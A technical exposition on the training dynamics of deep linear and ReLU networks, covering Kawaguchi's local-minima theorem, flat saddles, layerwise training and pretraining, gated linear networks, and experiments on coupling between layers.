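Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, kept only two of the seven assumptions: every path is active with the same probability ρ, and its activity is independent of the inputs and the weights. The other five (Gaussian inputs, separate inputs for each path, redundancy, uniformity and the spherical constraint) are unnecessary.

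With those two assumptions, the average output of the network is ρ times the sum over all paths of the input value times the path's weight. That sum is the output of a deep linear network with the same weight matrices. If the output is scaled by 1/ρ, the averaged network is exactly

W(L)⋯W(1) x.

Kawaguchi then sums the squared error between this average output and the target over all training examples. Unlike in the 2015 model, the layers remain separate matrices and the targets remain in the loss.

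The theorem is that, in a deep linear network of any depth and layer widths, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. It requires at least as many inputs as outputs, input and input-output correlation matrices of full rank, and, for whitened inputs, distinct data strengths. Baldi and Hornik had proved that linear networks with two weight matrices have no poor local minima, and in 1989 they conjectured the same for deeper ones.

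A network with one weight per layer shows how the argument works. With weights a, b and c and data strength s, the loss is ½(s − abc)². At a = b = c = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is ½s². Changing a and then b to a tiny number ε leaves the loss the same, but the loss now has a slope of −sε² in c, so a small change in c lowers it. Zero is therefore not a local minimum, because there are points of lower loss arbitrarily close to it.

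Kawaguchi's proof does the same with matrices. If the product of the middle matrices W(L−1)⋯W(2) has the highest rank the widths allow, conditions on the second derivatives show that any local minimum is global. If its rank is lower, small changes to the weights raise the rank of the products, without changing the loss, until the same conclusion follows.

For a network of rectified linear units, however, the bridge has two weaknesses. One is that Kawaguchi averages the output before computing the error. Suppose a network has one input x = 1, one hidden unit, weights a and b, and a target of 1, with ρ = ½. After scaling, it outputs 2ab or 0 with equal probability. At ab = 1 the average output is 1, so Kawaguchi's loss is zero. But the actual outputs are 2 and 0, each wrong by 1, so the average loss is ½, the same as for a network that always outputs 0.

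The other weakness is that assuming independent activity removes the mechanism that creates poor minima. In the same network with actual rectified linear units, if the first weight is −0.5 and the second is 1, the hidden unit is off and the output is 0. Small changes to either weight leave the output at 0, so the loss stays at ½ and the point is a local minimum but not a global one. In the averaged network, the same weights produce an output of −0.5, and gradient flow moves them to a solution.

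Kawaguchi acknowledged that the theory does not yet apply directly to practical networks, and concluded more narrowly that poor local minima in a deep network can arise only from the nonlinear activations, not from depth. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) examines such minima in two-layer networks of rectified linear units.

### Flat saddles

Kawaguchi's theorem does not guarantee easy training, because saddles can still slow it down. With two weight matrices, the loss at every saddle curves downwards in at least one direction. With three or more, there are also flat saddles, where the loss does not curve downwards in any direction.

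In the example with one weight per layer, the loss for two layers is ½(s − ab)², and its Hessian at zero has the eigenvalues s and −s. When both weights start at 0.01, the loss is about 0.0001s lower than at the saddle. With three layers, all the second derivatives at zero vanish, and the same starting weights give a loss only 0.000001s lower. This explains why small starting weights lengthen the plateau much more when L is 3 or more.

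Not every saddle of a deep network is flat. If a = 1 while b and c are zero, the second derivative with respect to b and c is −s, and the loss again curves downwards. Wendin and Altafini show that in aligned layers a missing mode contributes no curvature if its singular value is zero in more than two layers. They also show that the loss always curves downwards in some direction at a saddle where the network has learned a weaker mode and omitted a stronger one. Flat saddles can therefore occur only where the learned modes are the strongest ones. Networks with small starting weights learn the strongest modes first, so the saddles they pass can be flat.

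Larger starting weights can avoid the problem. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) classifies all critical points as either global minima, saddles with a descending direction, or flat saddles. It also shows that gradient descent does not encounter flat saddles in sufficiently wide networks with Xavier initialization, which sets the variance of the starting weights from the layer widths.

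### The spin-glass picture since 2015

Later comparisons with trained networks support the spin-glass picture only for networks that are too small for their data. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) compared the training of four networks, from a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights to a toy model with about 300 million, with the dynamics of a spin glass with three-spin interactions. Both systems slowed down without crossing large barriers, apparently because more and more directions became flat. But the networks' training loss approached its lowest possible value, and the weights then drifted along the bottom of the landscape, while the spin glass remained stuck in higher, wide minima. A network with too few weights for its training data did behave like a glass.

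The way the decoupled model is built suggests why. In the example with a million paths, the model has 100 weights but a million independent random numbers, and nothing in its energy corresponds to fitting every training example, which large networks can do. *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024) compares their zero loss to particles packed loosely enough that none press against each other, and notes that the landscape has many flat directions late in training.

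Another objection is that the spin-glass model implies a semicircular distribution of Hessian eigenvalues, whereas trained networks in experiments have several large outliers and many eigenvalues near zero. Baskerville and colleagues, who point out this mismatch, called the overall situation "far from clear".

Theorists still credit the approach but use spin-glass methods differently. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, write that treating the training loss as an energy has led to "tremendous insights". In their own work, the weights are random and fixed, and the energy is the network's output as a function of its input. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) cites the 2015 result but does not treat the weights as spins. *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2023) reviews both sides and, like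 the 2018 comparison, concludes that networks with too few weights converge slowly to bad minima, while larger ones go through a search phase and then converge. It calls the gap between solvable models and the observed training of real networks an important open problem.

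## Training or analysing one layer at a time

Another way to remove the coupling between layers is to let only one of them change. Some training methods train one layer, fix it, and move on to the next. Some theoretical analyses instead choose starting weights for which the other layers hardly matter. Neither approach needs the weight matrices to be statistically independent. According to *When Both Layers Learn* (2026), even for networks with one hidden layer, many analyses add a preprocessing step or alter the early part of training, partly to avoid genuinely training both layers.

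### What freezing a layer costs

Take one mode of data strength 1 in a network with two weight matrices, and let both of its weights, a and b, start at 0.0316, so that the mode strength is 0.001. When both layers train, the mode reaches half its strength after 3.45τ. If we freeze b, only a changes, and the mode strength follows

τ du/dt = b²(s − u).

The factor b² stays at 0.001, so the half-learning time is 692τ, which is 200 times as long.

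Freezing one layer stops the two layers from speeding up each other's growth. In joint training, this mutual growth raises the factor multiplying the error, a² + b², from 0.002 to 2. With b frozen, a starts out growing at a rate of 0.0316/τ and never speeds up. It must also reach 31.6 instead of 1 to reproduce the mode.

The table also includes a network with three weight matrices that each start at 0.1, so its initial mode strength is again 0.001.

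| Layers that train | Half-learning time, two matrices | Half-learning time, three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| One | 692 | 6,921 |
| Two | 3.45 | 34.5 |
| Three | – | 9.14 |

Freezing also hides the order in which a network learns its modes, because the growth rate no longer depends on the data strength s. Modes of strength 3 and 1 both take about 693τ to learn, whereas the stronger one takes 1.33τ under joint training.

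Freezing a large layer slows learning much less than freezing a small one. If b starts at 1 and a at 0.001, the half-learning time is 0.69τ with b frozen and 0.60τ when both layers train, because b would hardly have moved anyway from such an unbalanced start. Alternating quickly between the layers also does fairly little harm. Each layer trains for half the time, and the mode takes about 6.9τ. Learning slows most when a small layer stays fixed for a long time.

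Freezing a layer also affects later joint training. The conservation law for the layer gap b² − a² assumes that both layers train, and here the gap goes from 0 to about −1,000. If both layers then train together, gradient descent is stable at the solution only if the step size is below 0.002, whereas the limit at the balanced solution is 1.

### Greedy layerwise pretraining

Greedy layerwise pretraining trains a deep network one layer at a time, from the bottom up, without labels. It first trains the bottom weight matrix together with a temporary decoder matrix, which reconstructs the input from the hidden units. It then discards the decoder and trains the next matrix in the same way, using the first layer's outputs as input. Once every hidden layer has been pretrained, fine-tuning trains all the layers together on the actual task.

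This avoids the drawback of freezing because the layer being trained always has a decoder that grows with it. Each stage trains only two weight matrices, so the length of its plateau depends only logarithmically on the starting weights. Suppose a network with four weight matrices must learn a mode of strength 1 from whitened inputs, and every layer's weight starts at 0.0316. Joint training takes about 500τ to learn half the mode. Three reconstruction stages take about 17τ if each runs until it is 99 percent complete. Fine-tuning then takes less than τ, because only the last matrix is still small.

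Saxe and colleagues derived the condition for an aligned start, that the principal axes of the inputs match the task's modes, from the reconstruction stage. There the wanted output is the input itself, so the input-output correlation matrix is the input correlation matrix R. Its modes are the principal axes of the data, which are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and the data strengths are the variances along them. Let K be the matrix whose columns are these axes. If the encoder and decoder start small, they end up nearly balanced, and the encoder becomes

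W(1) = O M^(1/2) K^T.

Here O is an orthogonal matrix and M is diagonal. The diagonal entries of M measure how strongly the encoder and decoder have learned each axis, and they approach 1 during pretraining. An aligned start for the actual task has the form O D Q^T, where D is diagonal, so the two forms match if K = Q.

The axes do not all reach strength 1 together. The strength along an axis of variance v follows

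τ du/dt = 2vu(1 − u).

Starting from 0.001, a mode along a direction of variance 1 is almost fully learned after 10τ, while one along a direction of variance 0.1 has only reached 0.007. A short pretraining stage therefore mostly helps modes along high-variance directions.

If pretraining ran to completion, M would be the identity and W(1) would be orthogonal, which fits the aligned form for any Q. The condition K = Q still matters in fine-tuning, because the inputs are not white and the modes interfere unless Q^T R Q is diagonal. The test described earlier checks whether it is. It fails in the earlier example of a single output that depends equally on two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, where Q^T R Q has 3.82 and 1.18 on the diagonal and −0.71 elsewhere.

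MNIST passes this test, and pretraining did speed up learning there. But Saxe and colleagues compared pretraining with Gaussian initial weights of standard deviation 0.01, in a network with 200 units per hidden layer. This baseline was easy to beat because each hidden layer shrinks a typical signal to about 14 percent of its length. Random orthogonal initial weights did as well as pretraining.

Earlier work on nonlinear networks found that pretraining sped up convergence even compared with carefully scaled random weights. With good scaling and second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss, the final training loss could be the same with and without pretraining. This is what one would expect from the linear theory, because the starting point of a linear network changes the speed of learning but not the best solution.

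Pretraining can also align the first layer with the wrong input direction. Suppose the inputs have variances 4 and 1, the target output is the second input, and there is one hidden unit. Pretraining for reconstruction sets the encoder to (1, 0) because the first input has the higher variance. If we froze the encoder, the network could never learn the task. Fine-tuning can still learn it, but slowly. Passing the first input to the output adds error, which keeps the second-layer weight small, so the weight on the second input grows at a rate of only 0.24/τ, compared with 1/τ from small random weights.

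A wider hidden layer has room for both inputs, which may help explain a recent result on greedy training, where earlier layers stay fixed. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) compares greedy and joint training of convolutional networks in self-supervised learning. Greedy training was much less accurate in narrow networks, almost equal at 16 times the original width, and slightly better at 32 times. In the smaller of two architectures, this widening raised accuracy by 14.8 points for greedy training and 8.0 for joint training. In the larger one, the gap closed partly because joint training got worse in its later stages, so greedy training's final lead does not mean that coupling between layers had stopped being useful.

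### Smaller starting weights in later layers

Layers can also be easier to analyse separately when their starting weights differ greatly in size. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study nonlinear networks in which each layer, including the output layer, starts with much smaller weights than the one below it.

Consider a hidden unit with incoming weights w. Its update depends on the network's error, on the layer's input z, and on the unit's gain, which is how strongly the unit affects the output. If all the layers above are tiny, the output is almost zero, so the error is simply the label y. The gain is also almost the same for every example. A gradient step with learning rate η then becomes approximately

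Δw = η r (σ′(0) m + σ″(0) N w),

where r is the gain, σ is the activation function, m is the average of yz and N is the average of yzz^T. The other units in the layer no longer appear, so each unit learns on its own.

The vector *m* pushes all units along the same line, while *N* amplifies each unit's components along the eigenvectors of *N*. Because the gain can be positive or negative, the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues matter most. In a linear network *σ*″ is zero and only the push along *m* remains. The weights then grow at a constant speed, as *a* does early in the frozen-layer example. Finding several features for a single label therefore depends on the nonlinearity.

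Dandi and colleagues prove this approximation for layers that train one after another while the output weights stay fixed. The activation function must be smooth and zero at the origin, which rules out rectified linear units. For a layer that starts at scale α, the proof covers a training time of order α. Over that time, the push along m changes the weights by at most order α, the amplification by N changes them by at most order α², and the neglected terms together change them by at most order α³.

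This time is too short for the amplification to become large. But the paper's algorithm, which is based on the theorem, keeps only the strongest directions, as if the amplification had continued for much longer. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about how deep networks learn.

Small later layers would also not stay small if all layers trained together. In a linear network with a = 0.1, b = 0.001 and s = 1, b initially changes 100 times as fast as a, because each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight. By t = τ, a has grown to 0.16 and b to 0.12. Unless the training schedule holds b fixed, the difference in scale separates the layers for only about 0.01τ, until b has grown noticeably.

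The low-degree filtering algorithm uses no gradient descent in the hidden layers. For each layer, it computes m and N from the labels and the current representation, and keeps m and the leading eigenvectors of N. It then passes the selected features through a random nonlinear layer and repeats the process on the result. Finally, it fits a linear output layer.

Dandi and colleagues tested the method on classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles. With few training images or few gradient steps, it matched or beat gradient descent, whether gradient descent trained the layers one at a time or jointly. Joint training overtook the method with less data and less time than layerwise training needed.

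Another of their experiments compared the features that gradient descent learned in each of four hidden layers with those that the algorithm selected. When the layers were trained one at a time, the overlap rose in steps, as each layer's features moved towards the selected ones during its turn and then stayed roughly stable. When all layers were trained together, the overlap did not rise in steps. The algorithm therefore describes sequential training better than it describes the order of events in joint training.

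Others have argued that layers trained together in effect learn in sequence. *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights* (2017) gives a heuristic argument for rectified linear units with Xavier (Glorot) initialization. Each layer's largest singular value soon exceeds 1, and a lower layer's gradient contains more of these factors, so lower layers should learn faster and settle first. The paper also computed convolutional filters from the principal components of each class's inputs, without gradient descent. These filters performed as well as trained ones or better on MNIST and two CIFAR data sets.

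The conservation law limits this argument. Under gradient flow without bias terms, the squared norms of all layers of a rectified linear network change by the same amount. Lower layers therefore cannot grow faster in squared norm than upper ones, although the directions of their weights may settle sooner. The success of the computed filters shows that good features can be derived from one layer's inputs and the labels, but not that gradient descent finds them in the lower layers first.

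*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports more direct evidence that the representations of shallower layers converge before those of deeper ones during joint training. This is compatible with the low-degree filtering study, which found no staircase under joint training, because a layer can change at the same time as the others and still converge earlier. Bhandarkar and Hanin found that the first gradient step in linear networks changes the later layers' representations most, but their result concerns the start of learning rather than its end.

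### Training a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights together

Low-degree filtering leaves out the feedback that made joint training 200 times as fast in the two-matrix example. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, Dandi and colleagues restore part of it through the paired growth of a hidden unit's incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, with everything else fixed. For small weights the equations are

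dw/dt = c G^T v

dv/dt = c G w,

where c is a constant and G is the average of y g z^T. The vector g measures how sensitive the output is to each unit in the next layer, and z is again the input to the current layer. G plays the role that C plays in a linear network. Each of its modes pairs a feature of the layer below with a response of the layer above, and the incoming and outgoing weights grow together along that pair.

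The theorem bounds the error of these equations. If the incoming weights start at scale α and the outgoing weights start much smaller, both stay at most a constant multiple of α and differ from the solution of the equations by at most order α². The bound holds for any fixed number of growth times, so unlike the earlier theorem, it covers growth by a constant factor. It also allows the outgoing weights to catch up with the incoming ones, as b did in the example above. However, it applies to one hidden unit with the other units and layers held fixed, whereas in real training they change too.

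For two weight matrices and whitened inputs, the match with Saxe and colleagues' linear equations is exact if the remaining error replaces the label, which makes G equal to C − W(2)W(1).

With more than two matrices, the growth rate is no longer constant when all the layers train. If only two of the three layers in the table train, the third multiplies their growth rate by a constant 0.1, and the mode grows exponentially until it nears its data strength. If the third layer also trains, the growth rate rises as the weights grow. The difference is small at first: after 5τ, each trained weight has reached 0.16 with the third layer frozen and 0.20 without. But the mode takes nearly four times as long to become half learned when the third layer is frozen. In this example, training neighbouring layers in pairs recovers most of the missing growth, but predicting the learning time requires all three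 layers.

Feedback from the upper layers can also change which features the lower layers can learn. Suppose the label is y = ZS, where Z is a feature that the upper layers have already learned, with mean 0 and variance 1, and S is an independent feature with values 1 and −1. The average of yS is the average of Z, which is zero, so a method that relies on correlations with the label cannot detect S. If the upper layers send back Z, the lower layer can use correlations with yZ instead. The average of yZS is the average of Z², which is 1, so S can be detected.

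Dandi and colleagues built a more complicated version of this task, in which some of the relevant features cancel out of every statistic that low-degree filtering uses. Low-degree filtering and layerwise gradient descent both missed these hidden features. Joint gradient descent recovered them, as did a new algorithm that sends information from the upper layers back down. For inputs of dimension d, Dandi and colleagues predict that learning the visible features takes about d^2.5 examples and learning the hidden ones about d³, in the setting of their simulations. They derived these estimates from population averages and scaling arguments, without a complete proof for finite samples.

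On CIFAR-10, the new algorithm was more accurate than low-degree filtering at every training-set size. With a convolutional network and 5,000 images, it came within 0.15 percentage points of low-degree filtering's accuracy with 50,000. It roughly matched joint gradient descent on small training sets but fell behind on the largest ones, where its accuracy was about halfway between those of low-degree filtering and joint gradient descent. The settings for all these methods were chosen by test error, so the absolute accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic.

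They also derive a closed set of equations for a nonlinear network with three weight matrices, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Unlike those in Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, these equations depend only on the current state of the network. But they describe a continuous-time version of the new algorithm rather than ordinary gradient descent. The authors have not yet shown that the approximation stays accurate over the repeated corrections that full training would require.

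## Testing the predictions on nonlinear networks

A nonlinear network does not compute a product of matrices, so it has no matrix W whose modes we could measure. We can still measure how strongly each mode of the data appears in its outputs, and how its layers affect one another during training.

### Measuring modes from the outputs

With whitened inputs, a mode's strength is the average over all examples of the output along p times the input along q. For a linear network, this equals p^T W q. For a nonlinear one, it measures the linear part of the function the network computes. Saxe and colleagues tracked the modes of their tanh network this way. Nam and colleagues generalize the measure by allowing any function g(x) of the input in place of the input component. They average the output times g(x) and divide by the average of g(x)².

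An example with rectified linear units (ReLUs) shows how much of the linear formula survives. Let the input x have variance 1 and be symmetric around zero, let the target be sx, and let one hidden unit have a positive incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. The unit is on only when x is positive, which covers half of the average of x². Its equations are

τ da/dt = ½ b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = ½ a(s − ab).

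These are the linear equations at half speed. The unit fits the positive inputs but outputs zero for the rest, so the measured mode strength stops at s/2. A second unit with a negative incoming weight fits the negative inputs. Together they reach a mode strength of s, following the same sigmoid as a linear network but taking twice as long. For s = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the half-learning time is 6.9τ instead of 3.45τ.

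Tanh units behave almost linearly when their inputs are small, and sharing a mode among many units helps keep the inputs small. If 100 hidden units carry a mode of strength 1 equally, each has weights of 0.1, and tanh(0.1) is 0.3 percent below 0.1. A single unit carrying the whole mode needs a weight of about 1, and tanh(1) is 24 percent below 1.

A fair test is therefore to fit the time scale and the starting strength on one mode, then use those values to predict the other modes. The table lists the main predictions and the results that would count against them.

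| Linear prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger modes appear first, after a time roughly proportional to 1/s | Mode strengths throughout training | Weak modes appear first, or all modes rise together from small starting weights |
| Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau, logarithmically for two matrices and as a power for more | Half-learning times at several starting scales | The plateau does not change, or changes in the wrong way |
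| Neighbouring layers align | Overlaps between groups of top singular vectors | Overlaps stay at chance level after the network has learned the modes |
| With ReLUs, each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing squared norms differ by a constant | That difference, under plain gradient descent with small steps | It drifts much more than the step size explains |

Subtracting the best linear fit from the network's outputs also shows how much of what it has learned is nonlinear. If most of it is, agreement on the linear modes is weak evidence that the linear theory describes the network's training as a whole.

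### Gated linear networks

For some tasks, linear theory also covers the nonlinear part. A gated linear network is a linear network with switches that turn units or connections on or off depending on the input. Once the switching rule is fixed, each pathway through the network trains like a deep linear network on the examples for which it is on. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to reproduce the training of ReLU networks. In these networks, unlike in Kawaguchi's averaged network, the on-off states still depend on the input.

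A gated linear network can always match a ReLU network exactly by copying the on-off state of every unit, but the copy is as hard to analyse as the original. Jarvis and colleagues therefore look for a few switching patterns that give the same outputs throughout training. To solve the equations, they assume that the correlation matrices for the different pathways share their singular directions and that the weights align with those directions.

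Their simplest task has four examples. The first two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they differ (the XOR function), which no linear function of the two can compute. A third input is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear function can separate the classes whenever Δ is above zero. A ReLU network could use the third input, with one pathway per class, or it could use one pathway per example.

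The data strengths of the pathways predict which solution it chooses. A pathway that is on for one class sees two examples. Their first two inputs cancel in the correlation with the label, leaving a strength of Δ/2. A pathway that is on for a single example has strength

√(2 + Δ²) / 4.

The linear and XOR solutions have equal strengths at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. At Δ = 1 the linear solution is faster, with a strength of 0.50 compared to 0.43 for the XOR solution, while at Δ = 0.5 the XOR solution is faster, with 0.38 compared to 0.25. In simulations with 128 hidden units and tiny starting weights, the ReLU network's loss curve matched that of the faster gated network. So when Δ is between 0 and 0.82, the ReLU network learns a nonlinear solution even though a linear one could solve the problem.

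Jarvis and colleagues then trained networks to report the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The ReLU network learned one pathway that was on for every example and three that were each on in two of the three contexts, rather than the obvious solution of a separate module for each context. Each of these three also produced wrong answers, which the other pathways cancelled. With five contexts, the network learned five such pathways, each on in four contexts.

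The 1/s law also explains this. Removing inputs or outputs from a pathway's data can lower but not raise its largest data strength, so pathways that cover more of the data tend to learn faster. For the three-context task, Jarvis and colleagues prove that only one gating pattern reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the hidden units. The proof relies on simulation to compare the last two candidate patterns.

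The match was looser with a second hidden layer. The first hidden layer stayed on for all inputs, so it acted as a linear layer, and the timing of the drops in the loss varied from run to run. Across 100 runs, the ReLU and gated networks had similar plateaus and variation. The theory assumes that their singular vectors align with those of the data early in training, but this did not always happen. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the method is informative only if a few pathways are enough and someone can find the right gates. They recovered the gates of the three-context network with a simple clustering method, but have not shown that it works for larger networks.

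### Pushing one layer and measuring the others

The gated networks test the learning curves. To test how strongly the layers are coupled during training, Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, changed one layer of a partly trained network and measured how much the other layers responded.

Lee trained 1,024 networks to add two numbers modulo 113. Each had five weight matrices, with ReLUs and 256 units in every hidden layer. Half were trained with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models, and half with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added random noise, also with weight decay. All of them trained on the same 5,108 of the 12,769 possible questions, using the full set at every step. Small networks on such tasks often show grokking, in which they fit the training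 examples early but answer new ones correctly only much later, so their weights keep changing for a long time.

At many points in training, Lee copied the network, pushed one layer of the copy over 32 steps, and trained the copy and the original under the same conditions, including the same noise in the SGLD runs. The push changed the layer's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 256 for a square orthogonal layer of this size and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. In the AdamW networks, the push moved the weights by 10 percent of their norm.

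The response of another layer is the change in its stable rank from the original network, divided by the change in the pushed layer. Lee combined the two directions for each pair of layers, grouped the pairs by distance, and left out the first layer because its input never changes. The table gives the share of networks in which neighbours responded most, layers two apart less, and layers three apart least. If the order were random, this share would be roughly one in six.

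| Optimizer and delay after the push began | Pushes up to step 15,000 | Pushes from step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 511 steps | 30.3% | 99.6% |
| AdamW, 1 step | 23.2% | 97.5% |
| SGLD, 511 steps | 26.1% | 92.1% |
| SGLD, 1 step | 39.3% | 82.4% |

Early in training the responses were also weak, so training produces the order by distance. Lee checked whether AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, could have created this order. When Lee recomputed the one-step response with a plain gradient step, the order held in 28 percent of the AdamW networks at step 10,000 and in 81 to 87 percent late in training. The order does not depend on grokking either. Fourteen AdamW networks never learned to answer new questions, and late in training the responses of all fourteen followed the order after 511 steps.

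The SGLD result after 511 steps is less secure. These networks repeatedly lost and regained their accuracy during training, and Lee discarded any copy if it or its original did so after the push. Only 165 of the 512 networks had enough data left to be included in the 92.1 percent figure.

The order is also weaker than the percentages suggest, as the responses of the single pairs late in training show.

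| Pair of layers | Distance | AdamW, 511 steps | SGLD, 511 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 6.93% | 1.14% |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6.93% | 2.30% |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3.10% | 1.08% |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 6.42% | 1.24% |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2.89% | 0.87% |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 2.65% | 0.50% |

In the AdamW networks, layers 2 and 4 respond to each other twice as strongly as neighbouring layers 4 and 5 do, because layer 5 responds weakly to everything. Lee corrected for such differences by comparing products of responses in which every layer appears equally often. After the correction, layers two apart still responded to each other less than neighbours did in 99.4 percent of the AdamW networks and 72.7 percent of the SGLD networks, but typically only 6 or 7 percent less. With five matrices there is only one pair three layers apart, so the experiment cannot show how quickly the response falls with distance in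 deeper networks.

### Why neighbours respond most

Pushing one layer can affect another layer's next update by changing the network's errors or by changing the signals that pass between the layers. Lee found that the second effect was about 2 percent as large as the first in the AdamW networks and 5 to 16 percent as large in the SGLD networks. Two layers therefore respond to each other when changing either one alters the outputs in a similar way.

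Alignment produces this similarity. If the strongest output direction of one layer is the strongest input direction of the next, and the ReLUs pass it on unchanged, the signal along it is proportional to the product of the two singular values. Scaling either value by a given factor then has the same effect on the outputs. In a two-matrix linear network, the mode strength u = ab depends on a and b in the same way.

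Perfect alignment, however, would remove the preference for neighbours. In a balanced, aligned linear network with one mode, a push on any layer changes u by the same amount, and all the other layers respond equally, near or far. The preference arises because alignment is imperfect, so two layers' effects on the outputs become less similar with each step between them. Lee measured this similarity as a cosine, which is 1 if two layers change the outputs in the same way. For layers 2 and 5 of the AdamW networks it was 0.77, close to the 0.76 obtained by multiplying the cosines of the three neighbouring pairs between them.

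The results for the two optimizers fit this account. Late in training, the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers overlapped almost perfectly in the AdamW networks, and the cosine fell slowly with distance, from 0.91 for neighbouring layers to 0.87 and 0.77 for layers further apart. The SGLD networks were only partly aligned, and the corresponding cosines were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02. Better alignment thus seems to make the coupling stronger but less local, although the two groups also differ in their noise and step rule.

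Among networks at the same training step, those with better aligned neighbouring layers also had stronger responses between those layers. For AdamW, the correlation was 0.80 at step 20,000 but disappeared later, when nearly all the networks were aligned and little variation remained. For SGLD, it stayed between 0.36 and 0.62. Only the strongest directions are coupled in this way. When Lee calculated the effect of pushing a random direction or the tenth strongest one, the cosines were at most 0.03.

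Layers 2 and 3 were the only pair that never aligned in the SGLD networks. Their overlap stayed at about 0.05, the chance level for 256 units. Lee explains this with an extension of the conservation law. Weight decay shrinks the layer gap, as in a linear network, but ReLUs add a term for every pair of units that are not on for the same examples. At the end of training, this term leaves a gap that weight decay cannot remove. The strongest output direction of layer 2 relied heavily on units that were off for many examples, while those of layers 3 and 4 did so much less.

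Someone testing a nonlinear network should check which units are active together before expecting two layers to align. Lee's derivation covers gradient descent with noise and applies only approximately to AdamW, although the AdamW networks aligned best.

### Near-zero correlations between layers

An earlier measurement seems to contradict these results. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, trained a 256-channel convolutional ReLU network on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, using gradient descent with noise and weight decay, until its statistics stopped changing. They correlated the inputs to the units in different layers across 25 training runs. The six correlations between the four hidden layers ranged from −0.015 to 0.005, and none exceeded twice its sampling error.

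These correlations compare individual channels, whose numbering is arbitrary. Suppose a linear network with three weight matrices has learned one mode, with hidden directions r in the first hidden layer and r′ in the second. W(2) maps r exactly to r′, so the layers are perfectly aligned. But r and r′ depend on the random starting weights, so over many runs the first units of the two layers are as likely to agree in sign as to disagree, and their correlation is zero. A correlation near zero between individual channels does not rule out alignment.

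In Seroussi and colleagues' theory, the layers are also coupled through their kernels. A layer's kernel has one entry for each pair of training examples, which is the product of a unit's responses to the two examples, averaged over the layer's units. These averages hardly fluctuate in a wide network, so individual units in different layers become nearly uncorrelated, but each hidden layer's kernel still depends on the kernels of the layers directly below and above it.

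The data can change these averages a lot. When fully connected networks with three weight matrices learned to imitate a small "teacher" network, the variance of their first-layer weights along the teacher's direction was two to three times as large as in an infinitely wide network. The variance in the other directions hardly changed.

Lee's stable rank is also a property of a whole layer, so it can respond substantially to a push even when correlations between single units are small. Seroussi and colleagues describe networks at equilibrium, so their theory cannot predict a learning curve, while Lee follows changes during training.

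### Coupling between single weights

Individual weights in neighbouring layers are more strongly coupled from the start. De Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, wrote the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths, as Choromanska and colleagues did, but kept the shared inputs and the units' actual on-off states. They found that two weights that meet at a hidden unit reinforce each other's growth. This coupling is N times stronger than the coupling between weights in non-adjacent layers, where N is the number of units per layer.

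The number of shared paths may explain this. A path through two weights that share a unit must pass through three given units, while a path through two weights in non-adjacent layers must pass through four. Fixing the fourth unit leaves 1/N as many paths.

This is consistent with the lack of any order by distance early in Lee's networks. Each weight meets only N weights in the next layer but shares paths with all N² weights in the layer after that. The total number of shared paths is therefore the same for each layer, and the advantage of neighbours cancels over whole layers.

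De Jong and colleagues predict that, from small starting weights, units with strong incoming weights also develop strong outgoing weights. The strong units then link up into a channel from input to output. They trained 500 ReLU networks on each of four data sets, mostly with ten hidden layers of ten units, and kept those with above-median accuracy. They reported the predicted correlation between incoming and outgoing weights for three of the four data sets, and it was weaker in networks with larger starting weights. Later in training, the channel tended to alternate between widening and narrowing from one layer to the next.

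The conservation law for each unit's squared norms gives a simple reason to expect this correlation, since the incoming and outgoing weights of a unit that starts small must grow together. The agreement is only approximate because the networks were trained with Adam, under which the law does not hold. De Jong and colleagues also found some accurate networks without channels, so channels are not necessary for good performance.

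### The case for solving linear models first

Nam and colleagues argue from such parallels that theorists should study the layered structure before the nonlinearities. They make this case for several phenomena, the first of which is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as training time, data or model size grows. They modelled a network learning many parity tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is even or odd.

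Their model represents each task by a product of two weights, whose strength follows the sigmoid. A task that occurs a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn, so abilities appear one after another. After they calibrated the model on the first task, its curves closely followed those of a two-layer ReLU network as training time, data and the number of parameters varied. The sum of many such steps also reproduced the network's scaling law, the smooth power-law improvement with more resources.

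The second phenomenon is neural collapse. Late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer responds almost identically to all images of one class, and these responses span only about as many directions as there are classes. In a linear network with small starting weights, the layer gap stays near zero, so both layers end up with the same rank. The last layer needs only one direction per class, so the hidden representation also has at most one direction per class.

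Nam and colleagues also attribute lazy and rich training, and grokking, to the relative size of the layers.

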